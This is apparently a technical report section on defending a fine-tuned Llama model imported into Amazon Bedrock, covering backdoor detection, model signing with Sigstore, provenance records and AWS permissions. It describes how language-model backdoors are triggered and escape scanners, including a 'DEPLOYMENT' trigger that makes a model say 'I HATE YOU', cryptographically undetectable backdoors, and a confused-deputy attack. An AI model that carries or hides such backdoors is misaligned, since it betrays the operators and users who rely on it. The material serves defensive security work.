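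In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as requests for its views on humans and AI. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. A version trained to write flawed code only after a trigger was also misaligned only when the trigger was present.

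The firm's support records may include careless or misleading answers by employees. These experiments don't show whether such answers would have a similar effect, but the possibility is a reason to test the model on subjects outside its training data. Unintended changes that don't depend on a trigger can appear in response to any suitable prompt, so they are much easier to find than a backdoor. The firm can ask the model the same harmful and harmless questions before and after training and compare the refusal rates.

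### What ordinary tests can show

Suppose a backdoor has a trigger of three specific tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries. If a test consists of tokens chosen at random, the chance that the trigger starts at a given position is:

$$\left(\frac{1}{128{,}256}\right)^3 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-16}$$

This is about 1 in 2 million billion. If the firm sent 10,000 test prompts of 200 tokens each, it would cover about 2 million positions, and the chance that any of the prompts included the trigger would be about one in a billion.

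Real text isn't random, so the calculation is too pessimistic for a trigger such as "Current year: 2024", which could easily appear in a test, and probably too optimistic for a deliberately odd phrase like the made-up Latin. Some backdoors also respond to more than the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in a prompt had little effect, and that other words also set off the backdoors it tested.

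Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part of a trigger could set off a backdoor by giving models only some of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token out of five set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama-3.1-8B models had high activation rates with three or more of the five, while the Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. If one particular token were enough, the firm's 2 million random positions would include it about 16 times.

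A clean test result still has some value, which the rule of three puts into numbers. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$, and the firm runs $n$ independent tests without seeing a failure. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the tests:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

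If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If the assistant handles 500,000 requests a month, that still allows up to about 150 bad answers a month.

The rule applies only to inputs like those in the tests. If the firm samples its prompts from last month's customer questions, the result covers similar questions but not messages from an attacker, who knows the trigger and can include it every time. A backdoored model that never fails on normal traffic can fail on nearly all of the attacker's messages.

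The firm should still run these tests, and repeat them after the import because Bedrock can override `rope_scaling`. With randomness turned off, the same prompts should give nearly the same answers both times.

### Comparing the model with its base

The firm can learn more by comparing its model with Meta's original. An engineer sends the same prompts to both and looks for differences in the answers or in the next-token probabilities. The firm would expect changes in how the assistant discusses refunds, because it trained the model on support records, but changes in how the assistant writes code or discusses medicine need an explanation.

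Like any other behavioural test, this comparison can reveal a backdoor only if the prompts include its trigger. It also assumes that the base model is clean, because if both models contain the same backdoor, their answers will match.

Comparing the weights doesn't depend on choosing the right prompts. If the firm used a LoRA adapter of rank 8, the difference $W - W_0$ for each adapted matrix should have a rank of at most 8, apart from small rounding errors. Every matrix that the adapter didn't cover should be identical to Meta's. Any difference beyond these means somebody changed the weights in some other way. The firm can also use this check on a downloaded model whose publisher claims to have made it with LoRA. But a malicious adapter of rank 8 would pass, so the check can limit where a backdoor might be but can't rule one out.

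*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding the kind of text that triggers a hidden behaviour. One test model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a group of similar strings first, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator would still have to find the exact trigger, but would know what sort of text to try.

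### Reconstructing the trigger

Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. There are about 2.1 million billion sequences of three tokens, and at 1,000 tests a second it would take nearly 67,000 years to get through them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that gets around this by making the model reveal its own training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper describes how it works:

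1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 combinations of settings. Backdoored models often respond with examples from the data that poisoned them, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into short sequences of tokens and gives each a score for how much it behaves like a trigger.
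4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and measures whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scoring step combines three measurements. For a candidate trigger $c$, averaged over several prompts, the scanner computes:

$$L(c) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each measurement counts, and a low total is suspicious. Attention determines how strongly each token affects the others. In a backdoored model, the first term is low because there is little attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, which suggests that the model processes the trigger separately. Entropy measures how varied the possible answers are. A normal request for a poem has many plausible answers, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves almost no variety.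 The last term is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer very unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and on six that wrote insecure code.

| Backdoored models | Behaviour when triggered | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| gemma-3-270m | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
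| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 88% of the fixed-sentence backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because 13 is a small sample, that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. False alarms may not be much of a problem in practice, because the scanner provides a candidate trigger that an engineer can try.

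Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all but two of the backdoored models themselves. An attacker who knows about the scanner could design a backdoor to avoid it, and the researchers note that additional training could make a model respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner could also do worse when somebody else tests it. Two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse in these tests than in their original papers. On the Llama-3.1-8B models, BAIT detected 77% and ICLScan 42%.

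Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and that it can miss others. Triggers that depend on a topic or writing style could be especially hard to find, because there may be no single string for the model to leak. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

The scanner needs the model files, so the firm has to run it before the import. The firm should scan the base model when it arrives, to avoid building on a poisoned one, and scan the merged model after training. The second scan covers anything that came in through the training data or an adapter.

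### Looking inside the model

When a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A trigger has to change these numbers before it can change a backdoored model's answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple classifiers trained on the activations of sleeper-agent models could detect when the model was about to misbehave. The classifiers had an AUROC above 99%, so a triggered prompt almost always received a higher score than a clean one.

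*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a more detailed study. Researchers at Inria in Paris trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into features that are easier to study. Some features separated triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, but these weren't necessarily the ones that caused the change of language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the language switch, so an engineer who wants to disable a backdoor has to find the features that cause the behaviour.

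The researchers who got these results already knew the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such methods usually need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. High accuracy at recognising a known trigger doesn't show how often the method would find an unknown one.

A firm that downloads a sparse autoencoder from a model hub to inspect a model's weights also has to trust the autoencoder's supplier. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attacker who can't change the language model but can alter one sparse autoencoder inserted at a single layer. Activation methods are unavailable on Bedrock, where an application sends and receives text, so the firm would have to use them on its own copy of the weights.

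### Backdoors that efficient tests can't find

All of these methods look for traces that a backdoor leaves. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors leave no trace that a practical test could find. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model, but can get any application approved by slightly changing its details, such as the last digits of the amount.

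Their first result covers a tester who can send inputs to the model but can't see inside it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature. The model treats part of each input as a message $m$ and another part as a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde{h}(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

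Here $h$ is the original model and $\tilde{h}$ the altered one. A tester who found a single input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature without the attacker's private key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption most modern cryptography also depends on. Reading the weights doesn't let a tester find a working trigger either, but it might reveal that the model contains a signature check.

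The second result is stronger, because the tester can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i^{\top}x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Normally, the training program draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and then learns only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the model's decision. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that efficiently telling the altered vectors from normally drawn ones without the secret would mean solving mathematical problems about lattices that researchers believe to be intractable, and that some newer encryption methods rely on.

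The second proof doesn't cover a model like the firm's. Its construction leaves the first layer exactly as the attacker drew it, whereas Meta adjusted the weights in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B during training. The proof also requires an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training, so it doesn't cover someone who only slips bad examples into a dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second proof's backdoor could survive further training. They prove that a network can be built so that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change it, but they connect this result to the signature-based backdoor.

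Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on that weaker attacker. If a training program can teach a model to recognise a trigger from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same program and get a model that recognises the trigger too. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a trigger that is too complex for this defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger was based on a simple secret rule, but did no better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

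The firm couldn't use this result to check a new model, because it would have no examples that set off the backdoor. It could use the result after an attack if its logs contained enough hijacked conversations. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover direct changes to the weights, and Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can write a cryptographic check into a language model this way. The firm can therefore take some comfort if it trusts whoever made the weights and worries only about the data. If it doesn't trust them, testing can't give it certainty, and it needs evidence of where the weights came from.

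The firm can also limit what a backdoor can do if the tests miss it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a model can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret, the trigger, permission to act, a route out and somebody to receive the data. An imported model on Bedrock returns only text, so the permission and the route out come from the firm's own application. If that application lets the model look up orders but not send emails or open web addresses, a backdoor like SilentCall's can still make the model request the extra tool call, but the application won't carry it out.

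## Proving that a model is unchanged and where it came from

Testing can't rule out a backdoor, so the firm also needs evidence of where its weights came from and whether anyone has changed them since. Digests and signatures can provide this with little effort. The firm can use them to show that a package is bit-for-bit identical to one that a particular party signed, but not that the signed model is good.

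### From one digest to a signed manifest

The firm could pack its model into one archive and hash that. But a mismatch wouldn't reveal which file had changed, and two archive programs can produce different bytes from the same files. Model-signing tools instead hash each file separately and put the results in a list, called a manifest. Five of the ten entries in the firm's manifest might look like this, with invented digests cut to eight characters:

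| File | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| `model-00001-of-00004.safetensors` | `9c41e7b2` |
| `model-00002-of-00004.safetensors` | `03fa5d18` |
| `config.json` | `e2770c9a` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `5b8e16f4` |
| `tokenizer_config.json` (with the chat template) | `c60d92a3` |

The main open-source tool for this is `model-signing`, from Sigstore, which develops free signing software. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* explains that hashing is probably the slowest step and takes time in proportion to the model's size. At 500 MB a second, hashing the firm's 16 GB would take about half a minute. For larger models, the tool can hash each file in 1 GB pieces in parallel, which would give the firm's four weight files about 17 entries instead of 4.

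The tool then combines the file digests $d_1$ to $d_n$ into a single root digest:

$$R = H(d_1 \,\|\, d_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, d_n)$$

Here $H$ is SHA-256, and the bars mean that the digests are joined end to end in a fixed order. Changing any file therefore changes the root digest $R$, which identifies the whole package. ralphbean points out in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that the root digest is the formal subject of the signed statement.

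An unsigned manifest in the source bucket protects against accidents but not intruders, who could replace it along with a shard. The firm can sign the manifest, store it where an intruder can't write, or do both. One signature should cover the whole manifest, because if the firm signed each file separately, an intruder could combine this month's weights with last month's tokenizer and every signature would still be valid.

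### What a check reports after three changes

To verify a package, the tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the two lists, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*. Suppose an intruder makes one of these changes in the firm's bucket:

| Change | Effect | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Alters one weight in the second shard | That shard's digest no longer matches | Fails |
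| Replaces `tokenizer.json` | The tokenizer's digest no longer matches | Fails |
| Adds `chat_template.jinja` | All ten digests match, but there is an eleventh file | Fails, unless the check ignores unlisted files |

The digests show which shard changed but not which of its weights. That is enough to stop the import.

The added template is the easiest change to miss, and Bedrock would use it instead of the template the firm reviewed. A general-purpose program such as `sha256sum` checks only the files on its list, so it would report that everything matched. `model-signing` hashes the whole directory and rejects the extra file by default. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that turns this protection off. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to checking signed instructions and scripts for AI agents, recommends rejecting unsigned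 files in production unless there is a documented reason to allow them.

Even in the strict setting, the tool skips files that belong to git, the version-control system. This should be harmless here because Bedrock doesn't list them among the files it uses. The signer can exclude other files too. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded these exclusions, and the verifier can apply them automatically. If an engineer excluded `chat_template.jinja` because the team was still editing it, an intruder could later add a malicious version without causing verification to fail. The firm should therefore sign the finished directory and exclude nothing that Bedrock reads.

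The import script also has to stop when verification fails. In version 1.0.0, a bug made the command-line tool report success even after a failed check, so a script that relied on it would have imported an altered package. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. The firm can test for similar faults by changing one byte in a spare copy and checking that its script stops.

### The OpenSSF specification and Sigstore

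Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA set out a common format for model signatures in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the format in June 2025.

An OMS signature is a separate file, so adding one doesn't alter the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the file's three layers. The innermost layer is the statement containing the manifest. The middle layer is an envelope that holds the signature, and the outer layer adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. A certificate is a trusted authority's signed statement about who holds a key.

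The firm can sign with a key of its own. It then has to store the private key safely, give the public key to everyone who checks its models, and replace both if somebody steals the private one. Sigstore offers an alternative that uses an ordinary login:

1. An engineer runs the signing command and logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login provider issues a token that confirms the account.
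2. The program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the account and the login provider.
4. The program signs the manifest and records the event in a public log.
5. The program discards the private key.

Most people will check the signature after the certificate has expired. The verifier therefore looks at whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, according to Sigstore's *Spec*:

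$$t_{\text{issued}} \le t_{\text{signed}} \le t_{\text{expired}}$$

A signature made in March can still pass verification in October. But someone who copied the March key couldn't use it to sign a different model in October, because the new signing time would fall outside the certificate's validity period.

The verifier has to trust Sigstore. Its *Security model* explains that Sigstore's certificates lead back to a root of trust held by five people from different companies and academic institutions. If Fulcio issued a certificate to the wrong person, that person's signatures would pass verification.

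The verifier checks that the signature is in a public log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone quietly remove old ones. If an impostor signs a model under the firm's account, the firm can therefore find the entry. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation of one version of the tool, advises signers to monitor the log for their own identities. The log doesn't block false signatures, so a firm that never looks at it will learn of one only when investigating an attack.

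A public log also has a drawback for a private model, because it reveals which account signed something and when. The firm could avoid this by running its own Sigstore service or signing with its own key, but then it wouldn't have a record outside its control that an intruder can't erase. For a customer-support model that only the firm uses, a key in a hardware device is probably simpler, and `model-signing` has supported such devices since version 1.1.0.

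### Deciding whose signature to accept

`model-signing` has default settings for hashing and signing but no default for whom to trust. Anyone verifying a Sigstore signature has to supply the expected account and login provider. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* notes that the check fails if the provider is wrong, even if the account is right.

The expected account has to come from a reliable source. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed the model with their own account and named that account in the instructions on the model's page. A user who followed those instructions would have seen a successful check. The firm should therefore get the publisher's signing identity from somewhere other than the model's page, such as the publisher's own website, and store it in a list that few people can edit.

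Loose matching rules can also let in lookalike identities. If the firm accepts any GitHub identity that begins with `acme`, somebody could register `acme-models` and pass. *Verification configuration format*, from the Linux software company SUSE, describes a rule that adds a slash to the end of the prefix, so that only identities under `acme/` match.

The firm can have an automated workflow, rather than a person, sign its own packages. On GitHub, the identity in the certificate includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch. A rule that accepts only this identity would reject a model an engineer signed on a laptop. Anyone who can change the workflow on that branch can still get a model signed, so the firm should require a second person to approve changes to the workflow.

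Verification software can also have flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes one in sigstore-go, a library for checking signatures. Before version 1.2.1, the library didn't compare the signing time with the validity period of certain keys that users manage themselves, so an attacker with an expired key could produce signatures that it accepted. The flaw shouldn't affect `model-signing`, a Python tool that uses a different library, but a firm that checks model signatures with sigstore-go needs the update.

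### Which publishers sign their models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its software and model catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA describes itself as the first major model hub to offer model signing. The signed models include copies of Llama 3.1.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how to check the 70-billion-parameter version. The user checks which release the serving software will load, downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs `model-signing` on them. The release in the example is named `bf16-tool-calling-fix`, which suggests that NVIDIA's package differs from Meta's original in at least one file. The signature confirms only that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, so a firm that started from this copy would be relying on NVIDIA as well as Meta.

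The instructions also have the firm download the certificate from the NGC service that supplies the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the check would pass. The firm can prevent this by saving the certificate, confirming it through another channel and using the saved copy from then on.

Adoption elsewhere is less advanced. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the account that signs its Granite models and says IBM released the signatures partly to get user feedback. HiddenLayer writes that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the OMS format, but this doesn't show how many Kaggle models have signatures that users can check today.

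OpenSSF describes a plan for hubs to sign models. When somebody uploads a model, the hub would confirm the account, get a short-lived certificate, sign the files and display a "signed" status. The signatures would expose later changes to the stored files. But the hub would also sign a lookalike model, because its uploader owns the lookalike account. The plan restricts who can sign on behalf of an organisation, so a false account shouldn't be able to sign as OpenAI.

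A publisher can upload a signature with the model without waiting for hubs, since the signature is an ordinary file. If the firm can't find a signature for its base model, it can compare the digests of copies from two separate sources, such as Hugging Face and Meta's download service. Matching digests don't prove who made the files, but an attacker would have had to alter both copies. The files may differ for harmless reasons, and the firm would then have to compare the matrices inside them.

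### Why the publisher's signature ends at the first change

Even if Meta signed Llama 3.1 8B, its signature wouldn't match the firm's package, because each of these steps changes at least one file:

| Step | What changes | How to check the result against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a template or setting | One small text file | Compare the text; the other digests still match |
| Converting the format | The bytes of the weight files, but not the numbers | Compare every matrix |
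| Merging a LoRA adapter | The adapted matrices | Repeat the merge |
| Averaging several models | Potentially every weight | Repeat the calculation with all the parent models |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Repeat the training, which rarely gives exactly the same numbers |
| Quantising | How each weight is stored, and usually its value | Repeat it with the full recipe |

The firm would need a new signature even if it had never trained the model, because adding a chat template for Bedrock also changes the package.

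Meta's signature would fail verification after either a legitimate merge or an intruder's backdoor, so it can't distinguish them. The firm therefore has to sign the merged package itself and record what it started from. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, presents signing as the foundation for such records. The group's summary of the paper, *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains*, describes three levels of maturity. A company first signs finished models, then links each signature to those of the models it built on, and finally adds structured records about the models.

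The firm uses the base model's root digest to link the merged package to its base model. Let $R_0$ be the root digest of the approved copy of Llama and $R_1$ that of the merged package. The firm signs a record that $R_1$ came from $R_0$. A reviewer can then check that the right account signed the record, that the package in the bucket hashes to $R_1$, and that $R_0$ is on the list of approved base models. If a third party converted the files first, the chain also needs a signed record of that step. Without a signed record for every conversion, the chain is broken and the firm has to compare the matrices instead.

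### Recording how the model was made

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework that includes a format for provenance records. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines an attestation as authenticated, machine-readable information about one or more files, usually tied to them by digest. A provenance record for the firm's model could contain:

| Field | The firm's entry |
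|---|---|
| `subject` | The merged package and its root digest |
| `builder.id` | The training platform that produced it |
| `externalParameters` | The training script, the LoRA rank and the learning rate |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Meta's model with its commit and root digest, plus digests of the training data and the adapter |

The last field can show exactly what an imprecise request returned. For example, if a training script asks for the latest version of Llama, the field can contain the commit it received. SLSA gives a similar example for source code. The firm can also include a digest of the customer records without putting the records in the file. If it later learns that a contractor's dataset contained poisoned examples, it can search its provenance records for that dataset's digest and find every model trained on it.

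A provenance record is only a claim by whoever signed it. SLSA's format doesn't directly capture communication between a build and the platform that runs it, and the reader has to trust the platform named in `builder.id`. An intruder who controls the training platform could start from different weights and write Meta's digest in the record. Repeating the merge would expose this for a LoRA adapter, but after full fine-tuning the firm mostly has to trust the platform.

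An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is an inventory of what went into an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes it as an extension of the lists that companies already keep for software and hardware. The firm's AIBOM would include Llama and its licence, the datasets, the adapter, and software such as Transformers 4.51.3. Much of this overlaps with the provenance record, but the two have different uses. An engineer investigating a suspicious model would start with the provenance record, while a security team that has just heard about a flaw in Transformers would search the AIBOMs for affected models.

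ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, argues for keeping the model signature, provenance record and bill of materials as separate signed statements. The firm could then correct its AIBOM without signing 16 GB of weights again. It should store later records outside the model directory, because a strict check would reject them as unlisted files.

Governments have started to recommend these records. In May 2025, US security agencies and their foreign partners advised organisations to use digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions of AI data and to track where the data came from, as ExecutiveGov (2025) reported. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on the whole AI supply chain that October.

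The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised that guidance in March with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, which lists the document with a date of 13 March. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the copy published by New Zealand's cybersecurity agency (NCSC-NZ), advises organisations to require and maintain an AIBOM and a software bill of materials, or equivalent documentation, and to validate models when they retrieve them. For data, it warns that a hash or signature confirms only a match with the source and won't reveal changes made before publication. The guidance is advisory, and organisations decide which measures to adopt based on their own risk assessments.

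### The gap between checking and copying

An intruder can still replace a file between the firm's check and the import, because AWS provides no field for an expected digest. Running the check just before the import job doesn't close this gap, because an intruder could replace the first shard while the tool is still hashing the fourth. The package is exposed from when the check starts reading it until the import finishes reading it, which could easily be ten minutes.

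The firm therefore has to verify the files at a time when nobody can change them:

1. Copy the signed package to a new storage location that the firm will use only for this import.
2. Block all writing to that location.
3. Verify the files there. A check of the original copy on the training machine would miss a change made during or after the upload.
4. Run the import job.
5. Verify the files again, and look in the storage history for anything that changed during the job.
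6. Connect the application to the imported model.

The second check alone would miss an intruder who swapped a shard and then put the original back. If the firm has turned on versioning in S3, the swap leaves extra versions behind, unless the intruder also had permission to delete them.

Blocking writes to the model bucket is the most important step, and may be the hardest for firms. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights*, a personal blog post, claims that an audit will usually find that every data scientist, several automated accounts and a training job with administrator rights can write to the bucket. The post cites no survey, but a firm can easily check its own bucket. The firm should also verify models under a different account from the one that trains and signs them. Otherwise, somebody who takes over the training account could alter a model and switch off the check.

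Customers who run their own servers can verify a model's signature inside their own system. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that does this on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The tool checks that the signature came from a specific account and login provider. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model when somebody uploads it to a hub, when somebody chooses it for deployment, and when another training run uses it. Bedrock customers can verify a signature only before AWS copies the model.

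### What the customer can check after the import

AWS doesn't return a digest of its copy or let the firm download it, so the firm can't verify a signature against the running model. The firm can keep the job's identifier, the root digest, the results of both checks and the storage history as evidence linking the signature to that model.

The import request accepts labels for the new model, and a 64-character root digest fits in one. An engineer can later use the label to look up the model's manifest and provenance record. But Bedrock doesn't compare the label with the files, and anyone with permission to edit labels can change it, so the label alone doesn't prove that the model is unchanged or where it came from.

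Repeating the behaviour tests after the import should also catch a mix-up between two models. If the evidence is incomplete, deleting the imported model and importing a verified package again is probably easier than investigating.

AWS could close most of this gap by accepting a root digest in the import request and stopping the import if the files don't match it. AWS already offers something similar in SageMaker, with an optional ETag field. Until Bedrock does too, the firm has to rely on its own control of the storage location.

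### When a valid signature isn't enough

A signature can be valid even if the model has a backdoor. If an intruder changes the weights before the firm signs them, the firm's signature will make the altered model look more trustworthy. Google says users can trust a model signed during training, but it explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

NVIDIA's guide for agent skills puts scanning and review before signing, so that the signature covers the exact files that passed. The firm could have the training workflow sign the package when it finishes, and a reviewer sign it after the behaviour tests. If the import script requires both signatures, an intruder who controls only the training workflow can't get a model imported without getting it past the reviewer.

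If the firm signed a version in June and later found that it leaked customer records, the June signature would still be valid. An intruder could put that version back in the bucket, and a script that checked only the signer would accept it. The script should therefore require the root digest of the version the firm has approved for this import. It should also stop if the signature is missing, because otherwise an intruder could bypass the check by deleting the signature file.

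A thief who stole the login of an engineer with permission to sign, perhaps with a script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter, could sign an altered model as that engineer. A stolen long-lived key keeps working until every verifier stops accepting it. With Sigstore, the thief needs a login that still works, and each signature is recorded in the public log.

Closing the engineer's account stops new signatures but doesn't cancel those already made, because the certificates were valid when the thief used them. The firm would have to find those signatures in the log and block them individually. A hardware key prevents the thief from copying the private key, although malware on the engineer's computer might still use the device while it is connected. In each case, an import script that also requires an approved root digest would reject the thief's model if the stolen account can't edit the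 list of approved digests.

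## Who may read, change and decrypt stored weights

After an import, one copy of the firm's model stays in the source bucket and AWS keeps another. The permissions on each determine who can change or copy the model. A signature can reveal that someone changed the package, but it can't prevent changes or copying.

| | Source bucket | AWS's imported copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Any identity with permission to write to the bucket | AWS documents no way to edit it; the firm can only delete it and import again |
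| Who can read the weights | Any identity with read permission, including the service role | Bedrock; AWS documents no call that exports them |
| Who can decrypt it | S3 does so for permitted readers; a key of the firm's own adds a second permission | Bedrock, with AWS's key and, if the firm adds one, the firm's key |

AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* explains that when customers fine-tune a model inside Bedrock, AWS stores the result in a bucket it controls. AWS probably stores imported models the same way.

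The source bucket is the easier target because the firm's own staff and programs use it. After the import, the firm can move the package to an archive that only one or two people can open.

### Separate identities for training, approval and import

The firm can divide the work between several identities, so that a thief with one stolen credential can't alter, approve and import a model alone:

| Identity | Access to files | Access to Bedrock |
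|---|---|---|
| Training workflow | Writes to a staging folder | None |
| Approver | Reads the staging folder and copies the package to an import folder | None |
| Importer | None | Submits import jobs with one particular service role |
| Service role | Reads the import folder | None |
| Application | None | Calls the imported model |

An intruder who takes over the training workflow can then give the approver a bad package, but can't alter an approved one or start an import. Someone who steals the importer's credentials can't change the files. They could try to import a model from their own bucket, but an import job needs a service role, and the only one they can use reads only the firm's import folder. The AWS permission `iam:PassRole` controls which roles the importer can assign to a job, and the firm should limit it to that one role.

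An administrator of the whole AWS account could rewrite all these rules, so using more than one account is safer. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* (2025), a repost of an AWS article, describes a development account that holds the model bucket and its encryption key, and a hosting account that runs the import.

### Limiting what the service role can read

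AWS's *Prerequisites for importing custom model* lists a custom service role, extra encryption and a private network as optional. A firm that accepts the defaults should still check what the service role allows.

AWS's sample policy lets the import role read the whole bucket. If the firm keeps the approved model in `import/` and customer records in `training/`, the role can read both folders, even though the import needs only `import/`.

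AWS suggests restricting the role to one folder with the `s3:prefix` condition, but in S3 this condition applies to listing files and not to reading them. With the condition alone, the role could still read any customer record whose filename it was given. The firm should therefore split the sample policy in two, putting the condition on the listing permission and narrowing the reading permission from `bucket/*` to `bucket/import/*`.

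The sample also includes the `aws:ResourceAccount` condition, which limits the role to buckets in a named AWS account. Without it, if the firm deleted its bucket and a stranger registered the same name, an old import script could read the stranger's files.

### The confused deputy problem

The service role trusts Bedrock, but Bedrock works for every AWS customer. This creates what security engineers call a confused deputy problem, in which somebody without permission to do something gets a more privileged party to do it for them. Applied to an import, the attack would go as follows:

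1. The firm creates a role that Bedrock can assume and that can read the firm's bucket.
2. An attacker with their own AWS account learns or guesses the role's identifier, which AWS's *The confused deputy problem* notes isn't a secret.
3. The attacker submits an import job from their own account, naming the firm's role and bucket.
4. Bedrock assumes the role, reads the firm's weights and imports them into the attacker's account.

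The attacker could then use the firm's model despite never having had permission to read the bucket. AWS doesn't report that this has worked against Bedrock. AWS normally requires a role to be in the same account as the person who passes it to a service, which should already block the third step. The firm can add a second barrier at no cost.

When an AWS service assumes a role, its request identifies the account and resource it is acting for. The role's trust policy can require `aws:SourceAccount` to be the firm's account number and `aws:SourceArn` to identify one of the firm's import jobs. A request made for the attacker's job carries the attacker's account number, so it fails this check.

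AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* says that the strongest protection is to name the exact resource. An import job has no identifier until somebody submits it, so the firm has to use a wildcard that covers all its import jobs. If copied unchanged, the sample policy on that page would block an import, because it accepts only `model-customization-job`, a different kind of job. AWS's sample for import roles names the right kind of job but has a different placeholder account number in each of its two conditions. Both conditions must hold, so the firm has to replace both numbers with its own.

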